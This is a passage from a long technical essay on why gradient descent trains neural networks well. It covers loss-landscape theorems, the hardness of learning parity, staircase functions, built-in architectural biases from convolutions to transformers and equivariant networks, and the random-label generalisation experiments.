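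The function at the start of this section shows how large the difference can be. Its x part is g(x) = 3x⁴ + 4x³ − 12x² + 32, and we can add n copies of it, each with its own variable. Each copy has stationary points at −2, 0 and 1, so the sum has 3ⁿ stationary points. Of these, 2ⁿ are local minima, and only one is the global minimum. With n = 100, only about one stationary point in 4 × 10^17 is a minimum. Gradient descent still ends in a minimum from almost every starting point, so traps matter despite their rarity, contrary to the coin-flip argument. If each variable is equally likely to start positive or negative, the chance of reaching the global minimum is 2^−100, or about one in 10^30, and it falls further as n grows. About half of the variables end up in the shallower valley.

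Another reply to the post constructs a similar function from cosine waves. The post's author answered that such functions are artificial, and that deep learning deals with problems people care about, such as computer vision. That may be true, but this defence relies on properties of those problems, while the original argument relied only on the number of dimensions.

### Networks with proofs that there are no traps

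For some networks, mathematicians have proved that bad minima don't exist. The simplest are deep linear networks, whose layers multiply their inputs by weights with no non-linear function in between. The smallest one has two weights and the output w₂w₁x. If an input of 1 should give 1, half the squared error is

L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

The slopes are w₂(w₁w₂ − 1) and w₁(w₁w₂ − 1). Both are zero only when w₁w₂ = 1, which is a perfect fit, or when both weights are zero. The second case is a saddle, since raising both weights together lowers the loss, while raising one and lowering the other increases it. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that no two-layer linear network has a bad local minimum under squared error. Kawaguchi extended this in 2016 to linear networks of any depth and width,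 and showed that every stationary point other than a global minimum is a saddle.

The saddles can still slow training. If all weights start at 0.001 and the step size is 0.1, the two-weight chain fits its example in under a hundred steps. With a third weight, the loss is ½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)², and the slope for each weight is roughly the product of the other two, which starts at one millionth, so training takes about 10,000 steps. Each extra layer makes the saddle at zero flatter. Also, deep linear networks compute only linear functions, so Kawaguchi's theorem doesn't cover the tasks people use deep networks for.

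Ordinary non-linear networks can have bad minima. Suppose a network with one hidden unit, which sets negative numbers to zero, should output 1 for an input of 1 and 2 for an input of 2. If the weight into the unit is negative, the output is 0 for both inputs, and a small change to any weight leaves it at 0. The loss is flat around this point, so gradient descent doesn't change the weights. Wider networks are less likely to start this way, because with m hidden units and random signs, the chance that all the units have negative incoming weights is 2^−m. But width doesn't remove every bad minimum. Furman and colleagues cite proofs that bad minima are common in two-layer networks of this type and exist in almost all networks with more weights than the data require.

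A different kind of guarantee applies to extremely wide networks. When very many weights contribute to the output, each needs to move only slightly to change it, so over the whole of training the output is nearly a linear function of the weights. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler described this regime in 2018 with the neural tangent kernel, a table with an entry for every pair of training examples:

K(i, j) = ∇f(xᵢ) · ∇f(xⱼ)

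Here ∇f(xᵢ) lists the rates at which the output on example i changes with each weight. A large entry means that a step which raises the output on one example also raises it on the other. If r is the list of current errors on the training examples, gradient descent with very small steps changes them according to

dr/dt = −K r

In a wide enough network, K hardly changes during training. Its smallest eigenvalue, λ, is the rate at which the slowest pattern of errors shrinks. If λ is above zero, the total squared error falls at least as fast as exp(−2λt), so training cannot get stuck at a nonzero error.

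This holds for any labels, including random ones, so it explains how a network fits its training data but not why it does well on new examples. Zhao (2026) makes the related point in *From Approximation to Emergence* that such theorems may explain convergence at large width without explaining feature learning, the process by which hidden units come to represent useful properties of the input. If K stays fixed, the network uses the features set by its random starting weights throughout training.

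Other theorems concern paths through parameter space. Gradually raising the weights into a hidden unit while lowering those out of it to match traces a path of constant loss, as in the ten-weight network described earlier. Nguyen proved in 2019 that for some very wide networks, low-loss paths connect all the perfect fits into a single valley. Several groups have proved that networks of this kind have no bad valleys, meaning that from any imperfect setting, some path leads to a lower loss without climbing. These proofs require far more hidden units than practical networks have, and the existence of a path doesn't ensure that gradient descent takes it.

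### Parity, an easy rule with almost no gradient

Gradient descent fails to learn some rules that are simple to state and compute. In the parity problem, each input is a string of n bits. The label is 1 if a certain subset of the bits has an odd sum and 0 if the sum is even. The learner sees random strings with their labels and has to work out which of the 2ⁿ possible subsets determines the label.

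The subset can be found with school algebra. Let sᵢ be 1 if bit i belongs to the subset and 0 if it doesn't. Each example gives an equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose the strings 110 and 011 have label 1 and the string 111 has label 0. The equations are s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1 and s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0. The first and third give s₃ = 1, then the second gives s₂ = 0 and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the subset consists of the first and third bits. Gaussian elimination solves such equations systematically for strings of any length n, and it usually needs only a few more than n examples.

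A small network can represent the rule too. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, note that one hidden layer with k + 1 units is enough for a subset of k bits. The difficulty is in finding the weights, because the gradient barely depends on which subset is correct. To see this, write the label as χ_S(x), equal to +1 for an even sum over the subset S and −1 for an odd one. If the loss is half the squared error averaged over all strings, its slope for a weight w is

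∂L/∂w = E[f g] − E[χ_S g]

where f is the network's output, g is the rate at which f changes with w, and E stands for the average over all strings. Only the last term contains any information about S.

Any two different parities agree on exactly half of the strings, so the average of their product is zero. The 2ⁿ parities therefore behave like 2ⁿ perpendicular axes, and E[χ_S g] is the component of g along the axis for χ_S. As with the random steps in the previous section, the squared components add up to a fixed total, here E[g²], so their average is E[g²]/2ⁿ.

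If g has a typical size of 1 and n is 30, the average squared component is 2^−30, or about 10^−9, and a typical component is about 0.00003. An average over B random examples has a sampling error of about 1/√B, so a learner needs about a billion examples to detect a component that small, roughly the number of 30-bit strings. With 100 bits, it needs about 10^30.

By the kernel theorem, a wide network can still fit the labels of any finite list of strings, but it does so by memorising them, and its predictions on new strings are no better than chance. The calculation averages over all subsets, so it allows exceptions. A particular network may be sensitive to a few subsets, usually small ones. The parity of a single bit, for example, is a linear function.

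### From statistical queries to actual SGD

Kearns generalized this kind of argument in 1998 to statistical-query algorithms, which have no access to individual examples. Such an algorithm chooses a function of the input and label and receives its average over the data, with a small error. Gradient descent on the full data fits this description because every entry of the gradient is an average. Kearns proved that no statistical-query algorithm can learn all parities with a number of queries that grows only as a power of n, unless the errors are extremely small. The theorem does not apply to Gaussian elimination because it uses the exact label of each example.

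Shoshani and Shamir point out two gaps between this theorem and real training. The theorem assumes that an adversary may choose the errors, whereas SGD's errors come from random sampling. The theorem also shows only that each algorithm fails on some parity, which may differ between algorithms. In practice, training fails even on a fixed and obvious choice, the parity of all the bits.

Shoshani and Shamir closed the second gap for networks with one hidden layer and random starting weights, trained by gradient descent with a little random noise added to every step and a loss that rewards agreement with the label. For any fixed subset of k bits, the agreement between the network and the parity stays below exp(−k/18) unless the width, the number of steps or another setting grows exponentially with k. The gradients are so small that the weights move almost at random. The proof requires k to be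 at least 72 times a logarithm that grows with the width and the number of steps, so it doesn't cover the 30-bit case, but experiments show that training already fails on strings of moderate length.

The first gap matters because statistical-query bounds can be too pessimistic. In *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) list several problems where standard methods do better than the bounds predict, such as finding a hidden pattern in a noisy multi-dimensional table. They therefore proved limits for ordinary SGD directly, with no artificial noise. Their hardest target is sin(u · x), where x is a list of d normally distributed random numbers and u is an unknown vector of length √d. This is a continuous relative of parity, since the parity of a string of bits can be written as a suitable sine of a sum of bits.

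Barzilai and Shamir prove that, for large enough d, the loss of a two-layer network stays almost exactly at its starting value for at least exp(d^(1/3)) steps. With a million inputs, that would be about 10^43 steps. The result holds even if the hidden units compute sines, like the target. Every SGD step adds a multiple of the current input to a unit's weights. While the weights are unrelated to u, that multiple carries almost no information about u, so the weights follow a random walk. Only about 1/√d of their length then lies along u, which is too little to produce a useful gradient, so the walk continues. The proof assumes small steps and the same agreement-based loss, and it covers the sine target but not bit parities.

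SGD can learn bit parities on some networks. In 2020, Abbe and Sandon showed how to build a network, with carefully chosen starting weights, in which SGD carries out the steps of any given computer program. That program can be Gaussian elimination, which learns parity. By the same method, SGD can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn. This works because SGD processes examples one at a time, and the exact details of each one affect the weights. According to Furman and colleagues, the statistical-query bounds apply again under suitable limits on the precision of the gradient and the number of examples per step.

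Such networks, which Barzilai and Shamir describe as highly synthetic, are a poor model of ordinary training. The designer has already built the learning algorithm into the wiring and starting weights, and SGD only runs it. A claim about what gradient descent cannot learn is therefore always a claim about gradient descent with a given architecture and way of choosing the starting weights.

### Staircases

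Many targets are neither easy nor hopeless for SGD, but it learns them slowly. Barzilai and Shamir study one such family, products of p smooth functions that each depend on a different unknown direction in the input. When p is at least 2, SGD needs roughly d^(p−1) examples, where d is the input dimension. If d is 1,000, a product of two functions takes about a thousand examples and a product of four takes about a billion.

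Adding simpler terms to a target can make it much easier. Abbe and colleagues studied this effect from 2021 in what they call staircase functions. With bits written as +1 and −1, an example is

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The last term alone is a parity of three bits. If there are 1,000 bits in all, a learner searching for that parity by testing triples would have about 166 million to test. With the full staircase, the learner can find the three bits one at a time. The first term makes x₁ stand out among the 1,000 single bits, the second makes x₁x₂ stand out among the 999 pairs that include x₁, and the third makes x₁x₂x₃ stand out among the 998 triples that include x₁ and x₂. The learner then has only 2,997 candidates to test in total.

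Gradient descent can climb such a staircase without listing any candidates. Take a model with the output w₁x₁ + w₁w₂x₁x₂ + w₁w₂w₃x₁x₂x₃, in which each term builds on the one before. Because the three products of bits are perpendicular in the sense used above, half the average squared error is

½[(w₁ − 1)² + (w₁w₂ − 1)² + (w₁w₂w₃ − 1)²]

If all three weights start at 0.001, the slope for w₁ starts close to −1, so w₁ grows immediately. This steepens the slope for w₂, and the growth of w₂ then steepens the slope for w₃. With a step size of 0.1, all three are close to 1 within about a hundred steps. If the target and the model contain only the last term, the loss is the same as for the three-weight chain, which took about 10,000 steps. The wiring here fixes which bits matter, so the example illustrates only the timing. In a real network, the early terms also help locate the later ones.

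The hardest step of the staircase determines how fast training goes. The target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has an easy first term, but its second term adds three new bits at once, with no intermediate term to reward finding one or two of them. Abbe and colleagues call the largest such jump the leap of a function, and in 2023 they connected it with training that moves from one saddle to the next and stalls for a long time at each. They had proved in 2022 that, for two-layer networks learning functions of a few bits, a slightly looser form of the staircase property is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for SGD to learn from a number of examples proportional to the number of inputs.

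### Hard targets in a landscape without traps

Parity might be hard because its loss landscape has bad minima that the landscapes of easier targets lack. Furman and colleagues tested this idea in September 2026 with tree tensor networks, which are simple enough for exact proofs but can represent hard targets. The network is a tree with inputs at the leaves and the output at the root. A node with two inputs, each a short list of numbers, multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other and outputs weighted sums of the products. If every node has one input, the tree becomes a chain and the model is a deep linear network.

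The multiplication allows these trees to compute logic. If the list (1, 0) represents the bit 0 and (0, 1) represents the bit 1, suitable weights make a node compute AND, OR or "exactly one of the two". A tree of such nodes can represent any logical formula that uses each input once. Parity is one of these formulas, with "exactly one of the two" at every node. For 32 bits, it takes 31 nodes of eight weights each, or 248 weights. Since the trees can represent all parities, Kearns's theorem applies to them as it does to ordinary networks.

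Furman and colleagues nevertheless proved that every local minimum that is also a minimum-norm point is a global minimum with zero loss, and they checked the proof with the program Lean. A minimum-norm point has the smallest sum of squared weights among all settings that compute the same function. In the two-weight chain, the settings (1, 1) and (2, ½) both give a product of 1, but the sums of their squares are 2 and 4.25, and only the first is minimum-norm. If gradient descent starts at a minimum-norm point and takes very small steps, it passes only through minimum-norm points. Weight decay, the common practice of shrinking all weights slightly at each step, pushes the weights towards such points.

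The theorem requires that the tree can represent the target exactly, that the loss is squared error over all possible inputs, and that the wiring contains no loops. For each condition, Furman and colleagues give or cite an example of a bad minimum that can occur when it fails. For settings that aren't minimum-norm, they prove only that some path leads to a lower loss without ever raising it. The path first moves through settings that all compute the same function, so the loss stays constant. Once it reaches a minimum-norm point, it descends. The flat part may be long, so gradient descent can still get stuck at its start.

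If there are no bad minima at minimum-norm points, something else must make parity hard, and the proof suggests that it is how little the loss changes along the escape route from some stationary points. At a minimum-norm stationary point that isn't a perfect fit, some of the tree's capacity is unused. The escape route changes a connected group of N nodes all at once by a small amount t. Changing only some of those nodes along this route doesn't affect the output, because the unchanged neighbours cancel the effect. Changing all of them shifts the output, and at first the loss, in proportion to t^N, which is one ten-billionth when N = 10 and t = 0.1.

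For the parity of all n bits, Furman and colleagues examined the setting in which every weight is ½. The tree then gives "odd" and "even" a score of ½ each, whatever the input. This setting is a saddle of order at least n/2, because the output gets no closer to parity unless all n/2 leaf nodes and the root change together. With 32 bits, a move of length d lowers the loss by at most a constant times d^17. They conjecture that the true order is n − 2, which they checked numerically for 4 and 8 bits.

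This makes flat saddles a plausible but unproven cause of the difficulty. The theorem describes the surface around one setting and doesn't show that training has to pass near it. SGD is also noisy, and Furman and colleagues acknowledge that the noise might help it find a wide enough escape route. Still, their explanation agrees with Barzilai and Shamir's analysis, in which SGD fails because the landscape is too flat, not because of bad minima.

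### What makes a target learnable

The theorem about trees rules out traps for every target they can represent, including those that gradient descent doesn't learn quickly. The absence of traps therefore cannot explain why some targets are easy to learn, at least in these networks. The explanation must lie in differences between the targets themselves, which two formulas on the same tree illustrate.

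For four random bits, the rule "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)" gives a positive label to 7 of the 16 possible strings. The chance of a positive label is 5/8 if x₁ is 1 and 1/4 if x₁ is 0, so a learner that looks only at x₁ predicts better than chance and has a starting point for learning the rest. If the label is instead the parity of the four bits, the chance of a positive label is exactly 1/2 even for a learner that has seen three of them. Both rules need three nodes with eight weights each, and the theorem about minima covers both. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz identified this difference in 2019, in a study of how gradient methods learn tree-shaped logical formulas. In their analysis, learnable formulas differ from parities because the label correlates with individual parts of the formula.

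Experiments in which one network learns to copy another can hide how much the difficulty depends on the target. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) discusses why some researchers found it easy to reach a global minimum while others found it hard. A trained or randomly weighted network tends to compute a smooth and fairly simple function, so a second network should have little trouble matching it. But if someone constructs a network by hand to produce a complicated, jagged output, another network with the same architecture struggles to learn it, even though a perfect solution exists in parameter space in both cases.

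The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no learner does better than any other when averaged over all possible targets. The success of gradient descent on images, speech and text must therefore depend on the structure of those tasks. Staircases and informative parts are two candidates for that structure, and they seem plausible for natural data. A small patch of fur in a photograph gives some evidence of which animal it shows, and a single word narrows down the next one. But none of the theorems in landscape theory measure how much of this structure real data contain, so the theory can only make this explanation plausible.

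## The structure built into the network and how general it is

Before training starts, the architecture determines which functions the search can reach and how many weights it has to set. Some of this structure would help with almost any data, and some reflects knowledge of one kind of task. The optimisation view is weaker if people have to design much of this structure again for each task.

### Removing and sharing weights

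Suppose the first layer of an image network turns a picture of 28 by 28 pixels into six feature maps of the same size, each recording where one pattern occurs. The picture has 784 pixels and the maps have 4,704 values in total. If a separate weight connects each pixel to each value, the layer needs 784 × 4,704 = 3,687,936 weights. If each value depends only on the 3 by 3 block of pixels around its position, the layer needs 9 × 4,704 = 42,336. If all positions in a map also share the same nine weights, it needs only 6 × 9 = 54.

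A layer with both restrictions is a convolutional layer, and the network that Pakman and colleagues studied starts with one. Each weight in that network has two possible values, so the restrictions reduce the number of possible settings for the layer from 2^3,687,936 to 2^54.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes a convolutional network as a fully connected one with some weights removed and others shared. Removing the long-range weights assumes locality, meaning that the first useful clues, such as edges, fit into a small patch. Sharing weights assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. If the picture shifts, the feature maps shift with it, a property called translation equivariance. More generally, a network f is equivariant to a set of transformations if f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every transformation g in the set. Sharing also means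 that an edge anywhere in any training picture helps to set the same nine weights.

Scrambling the pixels of every picture in the same way removes a convolutional network's advantage over a fully connected one, because that advantage depends on neighbouring pixels being related. The fully connected network learns as well as before, since its random starting weights are drawn the same way for every pixel.

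A hard restriction does harm when its assumption is only roughly true. Wilson prefers soft biases, which make some solutions more likely without ruling out the rest. A soft version of the layer above would keep all 3.7 million weights but add a penalty to the loss for long-range weights and for differences between weights that a convolution would share. Training could then depart from the assumption if the evidence in the data was strong enough. Wilson cites experiments from 2021 in which a soft bias towards a symmetry often worked as well as building it in when the data had exactly that symmetry, and far better when the symmetry was only approximate.

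### Depth and problems that break into steps

A well-known theorem guarantees that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough units, but the number it needs can be absurdly large. Suppose the input is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and we know only that the target function never changes faster than its input. To know the function everywhere to within ε, we need its value at points about ε apart, and there are roughly ε^(−d) of those. Smoother functions need fewer. DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved in 1989 that for functions with r bounded derivatives, the number of parameters must be at least of the order of

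ε^(−d/r)

for any method whose parameters vary continuously with the target. With ε = 0.1 and r = 2, a function of two inputs needs about 10 parameters, and a function of 784 pixels needs about 10^392. This is the curse of dimensionality. Under the theorem's condition it holds at any depth, so networks of practical size can classify pictures only because the functions involved are far from arbitrary.

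Functions composed of small parts avoid the curse of dimensionality. Suppose a function of eight inputs is a tree in which four parts each combine two inputs, two more parts combine those results in pairs, and a last part produces the output. Each of the seven parts has two inputs, so it needs about ε^(−2/r) parameters. With r = 1 and ε = 0.01, the tree needs about 70,000 parameters, while an arbitrary function of eight inputs needs about 10^16. Errors in the lower parts affect the higher ones, but if no part is very steep, this changes the total only by a constant factor. For d inputs the total is (d − 1)ε^(−2/r), which grows linearly with d.

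A deep network can follow such a tree layer by layer. Stacked convolutional layers have a particular version of it built in, where each part combines values from a small neighbourhood. A value in the second 3 by 3 layer depends on a block of 5 by 5 pixels, and a value in the tenth depends on a block of 21 by 21.

Depth-separation theorems describe functions that a deep network can represent with few units but a shallow network can represent only with a huge number. The standard example uses a function T that folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half. T(x) equals 2x up to ½ and 2 − 2x after that, and two hidden ReLU units can compute it. Applying T k times in a row gives a sawtooth with 2^k straight pieces. A deep network that applies T 20 times has 40 hidden units and produces 1,048,576 pieces. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit adds at most one bend, so the same sawtooth needs at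 least 1,048,575 units.

Nearly all the functions in these theorems are built up step by step, which supports the idea that depth suits problems that break into steps. But mathematicians chose them to make the proofs work, and the theorems don't imply that photographs or sentences resemble them. The theorems also concern what a network can represent, which may differ from what training finds. For example, a few thousand random points from a sawtooth with half a million teeth look like noise, and gradient descent fails in practice to learn parity, even though a tree of small parts can represent it with few weights. Real tasks must have some structure that avoids the curse of dimensionality. Composition is a good candidate, but the bound would also allow others, such as targets that depend on only a few combinations of the inputs.

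### The no-free-lunch theorem

There are eight possible inputs of three bits. Suppose a learner has seen the labels of all of them except 110 and 111, and each label equals the input's first bit. There are four ways to label the remaining two inputs. A learner that continues the pattern predicts 1 for both. It gets both right in one of the four cases, one right in two cases and neither right in the last, so on average it gets half right. A learner that predicts 0 for both has the same average, and so does one that tosses a coin.

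The no-free-lunch theorem from the previous section generalises this example. Wolpert proved in 1996 that, for problems with two labels, the average is 50% for every learner. People often cite the theorem to argue that each kind of problem needs a learner designed for it.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that the average is over the wrong problems, because it counts all labellings equally and nearly all of them are noise. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Because there are few short programs, at most a fraction 2^(1−k) of all strings can be shortened by k bits. Fewer than one in 10^29 random labellings can be shortened by 100 bits. The labels of real data sets are much more compressible. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to encode the labels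 of pictures and of many tables of data, and the encoded labels and compressed network together were usually much smaller than the raw labels.

Compressibility matters because it limits how badly a learner can generalise. If a trained network makes few errors on n training examples and compresses to K bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ

error on new examples ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

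If a network compresses to 1,000 bytes after training on 100,000 examples, then with 99% confidence its error on new examples is at most 17 percentage points above its training error. This bound does not depend on the number of weights, so a very large network can still have a useful guarantee if training leads to a compressible solution.

To test how general one bias is, Goldblum and colleagues gave convolutional networks data they were not designed for. They took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays and turned each row into a small picture, with one pixel per column. Neighbouring pixels in these pictures have no special relation, yet the networks predicted the labels well, and the formula accounted for most of their accuracy. So besides its assumptions about pictures, a convolutional network has a broad bias towards simple rules, which suits many kinds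 of data.

Wilson uses polynomials to illustrate the same approach of combining a flexible model with a preference for simplicity. A 15th-order polynomial can fit complicated curves but performs badly on small data sets. Wilson added a penalty Σⱼ γ^j wⱼ², where wⱼ is the coefficient of x^j and γ is greater than 1, so that the coefficients of higher powers are penalised more heavily. On three test problems, the penalised polynomial did at least as well as both a quadratic and an ordinary 15th-order polynomial at every training set size.

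The reply refutes the argument from Wolpert's theorem, since nobody needs a learner that does well on noise. But a broad bias might still be worse than a specialised one. For example, a network with a broad bias might predict flight delays well, but not as well as a network designed for tables. The textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) treats the advantage of one architecture over another as highly dependent on the data and the task. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how much specialised design helps.

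### From hand-built features to transformers

Sutton drew his "bitter lesson" from the history of such experiments, in which built-in human knowledge usually helped for a while, but more general methods eventually worked better. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed programs based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed image features, though Sutton notes that the vision networks of 2019 still used convolution and certain kinds of invariance.

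The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, drops locality as well. It works on a list of n items, each described by d numbers. The items can be pieces of words, patches of a picture or atoms in a molecule. Its central operation, attention, updates the table X, which has one row per item:

X ← X + softmax[(XW_Q)(XW_K)ᵀ] XW_V

The expression in square brackets gives a score for every pair of items. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and each item then receives a mix of information from all the items in those proportions. Training sets the three tables of weights, W_Q, W_K and W_V. Nothing in the formula makes nearby items count for more than distant ones.

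Transformers still have a lot of structure built in. With 1,000 items of 1,000 numbers each, the three tables can have three million weights in total, while a fully connected layer with inputs and outputs of the same size would have 10^12. The transformer needs fewer because it uses the same weights for every item, as a convolution does for every position. Reordering the items only reorders the results. This is useful for atoms, but the meaning of a sentence depends on word order, so language models need extra information about it. Calling transformers "domain-general" can therefore only mean that their built-in assumptions hold in many domains.

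A network with weaker built-in assumptions usually needs more data. Goldblum and colleagues compared GoogLeNet, a small convolutional network, with ViT-B/16, a large vision transformer. GoogLeNet did better on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 50,000 training images each, and the transformer did better on ImageNet, which has more than a million. The networks also differ in size, so locality may not explain the whole difference. A weighted average of the two networks' outputs, with a penalty for relying on the transformer, did well on both small and large data sets. With enough data, a transformer can also learn the structure built into a convolutional network. Wilson cites work from 2023 in which trained vision transformers were sometimes more translation-equivariant than convolutional networks, whose equivariance is not quite exact in practice.

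Protein folding is a harder test, because its best-known programs contain a lot of specialised design. AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. It compares the sequence with those of related proteins, keeps a separate description of every pair of amino acids, and updates those descriptions in groups of three, since the relations among any three amino acids have to be consistent. *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) replaces all of this with standard transformer blocks with three billion weights. On CAMEO22, a set of 183 proteins, SimpleFold's average score for overall shape was 0.837 out of 1, against 0.863 for AlphaFold2. On the more difficult CASP14 set, it scored 0.720 against 0.845.

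Some of the design left out of SimpleFold's network still influenced it through the training data. Wang and colleagues trained the largest model on about 160,000 structures from experiments and nearly nine million predicted by AlphaFold2 and ESMFold, another specialised program. SimpleFold also uses a description of each sequence from a separate network already trained on proteins. The results show that a transformer can represent most of what the specialised programs compute, but not that it would have learned as much from experimental data alone.

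Other groups have kept the specialised parts. *SeedFold* (2025) widened the description of each pair from 128 numbers to 512, and reports that this kind of widening improved a folding model more than other ways of enlarging it. *TurboPairFormer* (October 2026) presented faster software for the triangle steps in OpenFold3, a more recent folding program.

### Built-in symmetry at larger scales

If built-in knowledge only makes up for a shortage of data, its value should fade as training grows. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tested this on colliding objects. A network had to predict the positions of several rigid objects at one moment from their positions at two others. The laws of motion are the same in every direction if gravity turns with the scene, so an ideal network's predictions rotate with its input. One transformer had this symmetry built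 in, along with symmetry under shifts and reflections, and the other had to learn them.

When training data were scarce, the symmetric transformer did much better, though the ordinary transformer caught up after thousands of passes over the data with randomly transformed copies of the scenes. With plentiful data, the symmetric transformer still had about half the loss for the same amount of computation, at every budget from 10^16 to 10^19 arithmetic operations. The ordinary transformer's loss fell as the computation to the power −0.268, so it would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its loss and match the symmetric one. But the symmetric version's software was less efficient, and training times for equal amounts of arithmetic differed by up to a factor of ten, which could cancel most of the advantage. The ordinary transformer also had some physics built in. Brehmer and colleagues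 designed the output of both networks to keep objects rigid, because this had improved the results substantially.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage can grow. Their networks predicted a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. For each type of network, the lowest loss reached with computation C was roughly proportional to C^(−γ). The table gives γ for each type and the implied increase in computation needed to halve the loss.

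| Network | Rotational structure built in | γ | Computation needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message-passing network | None | 0.142 | × 132 |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | × 55 |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | × 15 |
| eSEN | More detailed directional quantities | 0.403 | × 5.6 |

These networks differ in more than symmetry, but γ also rose within a single design, eSEN, when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh gave it finer directional detail. Training the plain network on rotated copies of each molecule did not improve its exponent. Extra layers made the plain network worse, while the symmetric ones kept improving up to a depth of 12 to 16 layers, so whether extra depth helps also depends on the rest of the design.

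The plain network in this study was not a transformer because Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that transformers became unstable on the task as they grew. Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, got one to work on the same collection of molecules. Its only inputs were the types and coordinates of the atoms and properties of the whole molecule, such as charge. With a billion weights and the same amount of training computation as eSEN, it reached competitive accuracy.

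The transformer had also learned some of the structure that designers usually build in. In its early layers, the share of attention between two atoms fell roughly with the square of their distance, and dropped off at around 6 to 12 ångströms, where designers of specialised networks usually place a cutoff. To check that this came from the data, Kreiman and colleagues made up three laws, in which the energy of a pair of atoms fell with the first, second or fourth power of their distance. The attention pattern followed whichever law they had used, and matched it more accurately with more data and larger models.

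The two studies are compatible. Kreiman and colleagues matched eSEN at one level of computation, which doesn't show which model's loss would fall faster with more computation. The exponents of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh come from models small enough to train on a single graphics processor, and they aren't evidence about transformers. For now, a general architecture can compete in this field, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that built-in symmetry becomes useless at scale. Rotational symmetry is also a fairly general assumption, since it holds for both molecules and falling objects.

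### The search for architectures

The opposite extreme from a general architecture is wiring so specialised that the weights hardly need training. Gaier and Ha (2019) searched for such wirings in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*. They started with very sparse networks and tested each one with the same weight on every connection, trying six values between −2 and 2 in turn. They kept the wirings with the best average scores, somewhat favouring those with fewer connections, and varied them by adding units and connections or changing a unit's activation function.

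One task was to swing up a pole on a moving cart and balance it. With a random shared weight, the best wiring scored 515 on average, while an ordinary network scored 7. The best wiring scored 723 with the best shared weight and 932 when every weight was trained separately, slightly more than the 918 the ordinary network scored after training. On handwritten digits, a wiring with 1,849 connections and a single shared weight reached about 92% accuracy, as good as a one-layer network with thousands of trained weights.

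Finding the wiring still required a search. For the digits, Gaier and Ha ran 4,096 generations of 960 networks, or nearly four million candidates, each tested with several weights. The weights also still mattered, because the networks failed when each connection had its own random weight. Gaier and Ha had originally wanted networks that work under that condition, and at one point they seemed to have succeeded. But a bug had given all the connections the same random value, and trying to understand this result changed their approach.

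Researchers who design architectures by hand are also running a search. They propose a design, train it, compare its score with those of other designs and build on the best. No gradient runs through this outer search, so it is closer to the blind methods described earlier, and testing a candidate can take a whole training run. Goldblum and colleagues treat the researcher and the chosen model as a single learner and ask how much such a choice could overfit. Even if someone picked the best of 100 million models on 20,000 test examples, they calculate, its error on new data would be less than 3.4 percentage points higher, with over 99% confidence. (The formula given earlier, with the logarithm of the number of models in place of K ln 2, gives 2.4.)

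The gap is so small because specifying one of 100 million models takes only about 27 bits. Architectures can also be described briefly. Goldblum and colleagues mention a nearly state-of-the-art vision model that takes only 280 characters of code, although that code relies on a large software library. So human designers rule out almost all of the raw parameter space with very little information, and most of what distinguishes one trained network from another has to come from the data.

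Much of that pruning applies across domains. Networks for text, pictures, proteins and molecules all use weight sharing and stacked layers, and weight sharing alone accounts for the largest reductions in the counts above. For language and vision, little else seems necessary when there is enough data. Specialised structure still helps with molecules and proteins, sometimes a great deal, so success there depends partly on what designers know about the task. People also contribute by choosing the training data, such as the millions of predicted structures used for SimpleFold.

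The outer search also affects how we should judge gradient descent, because over decades of trial and error researchers have mostly kept architectures that it can train. Gaier and Ha's evolved digit networks had not been selected for this. Tuning their separate weights with backpropagation improved accuracy, but blind search found better weights. Gaier and Ha suspect that the unusual mixture of functions in the evolved units made the loss landscape harder for gradient methods.

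## Why simple functions take up more of the parameter space

A large network can fit its training data perfectly with countless different functions, nearly all of which would do badly on new examples. Training seldom ends at one that does badly, perhaps because functions that are simple to describe take up much more of the parameter space than complex ones.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the label of every CIFAR-10 training image with one of the ten categories chosen at random, then trained standard networks with the same settings they used for the true labels. A small version of Inception, a convolutional network with about 1.6 million weights, still matched all 50,000 random labels, and training took longer only by a small factor. It classified 9.8% of new images correctly,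 no better than guessing. When trained on the true labels, it also matched all of them, and it classified 85.8% of new images correctly.

The network, the optimiser and the perfect fit were the same in both cases, so none of them alone can explain why the network generalised in only one. Standard measures against overfitting don't explain it either. Adding randomly cropped images and weight decay raised test accuracy from 85.8% to 89.1%, which is useful but small compared with the gap between 9.8% and 85.8%. Memorising labels doesn't require an especially large network. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, that is 103,072 weights.

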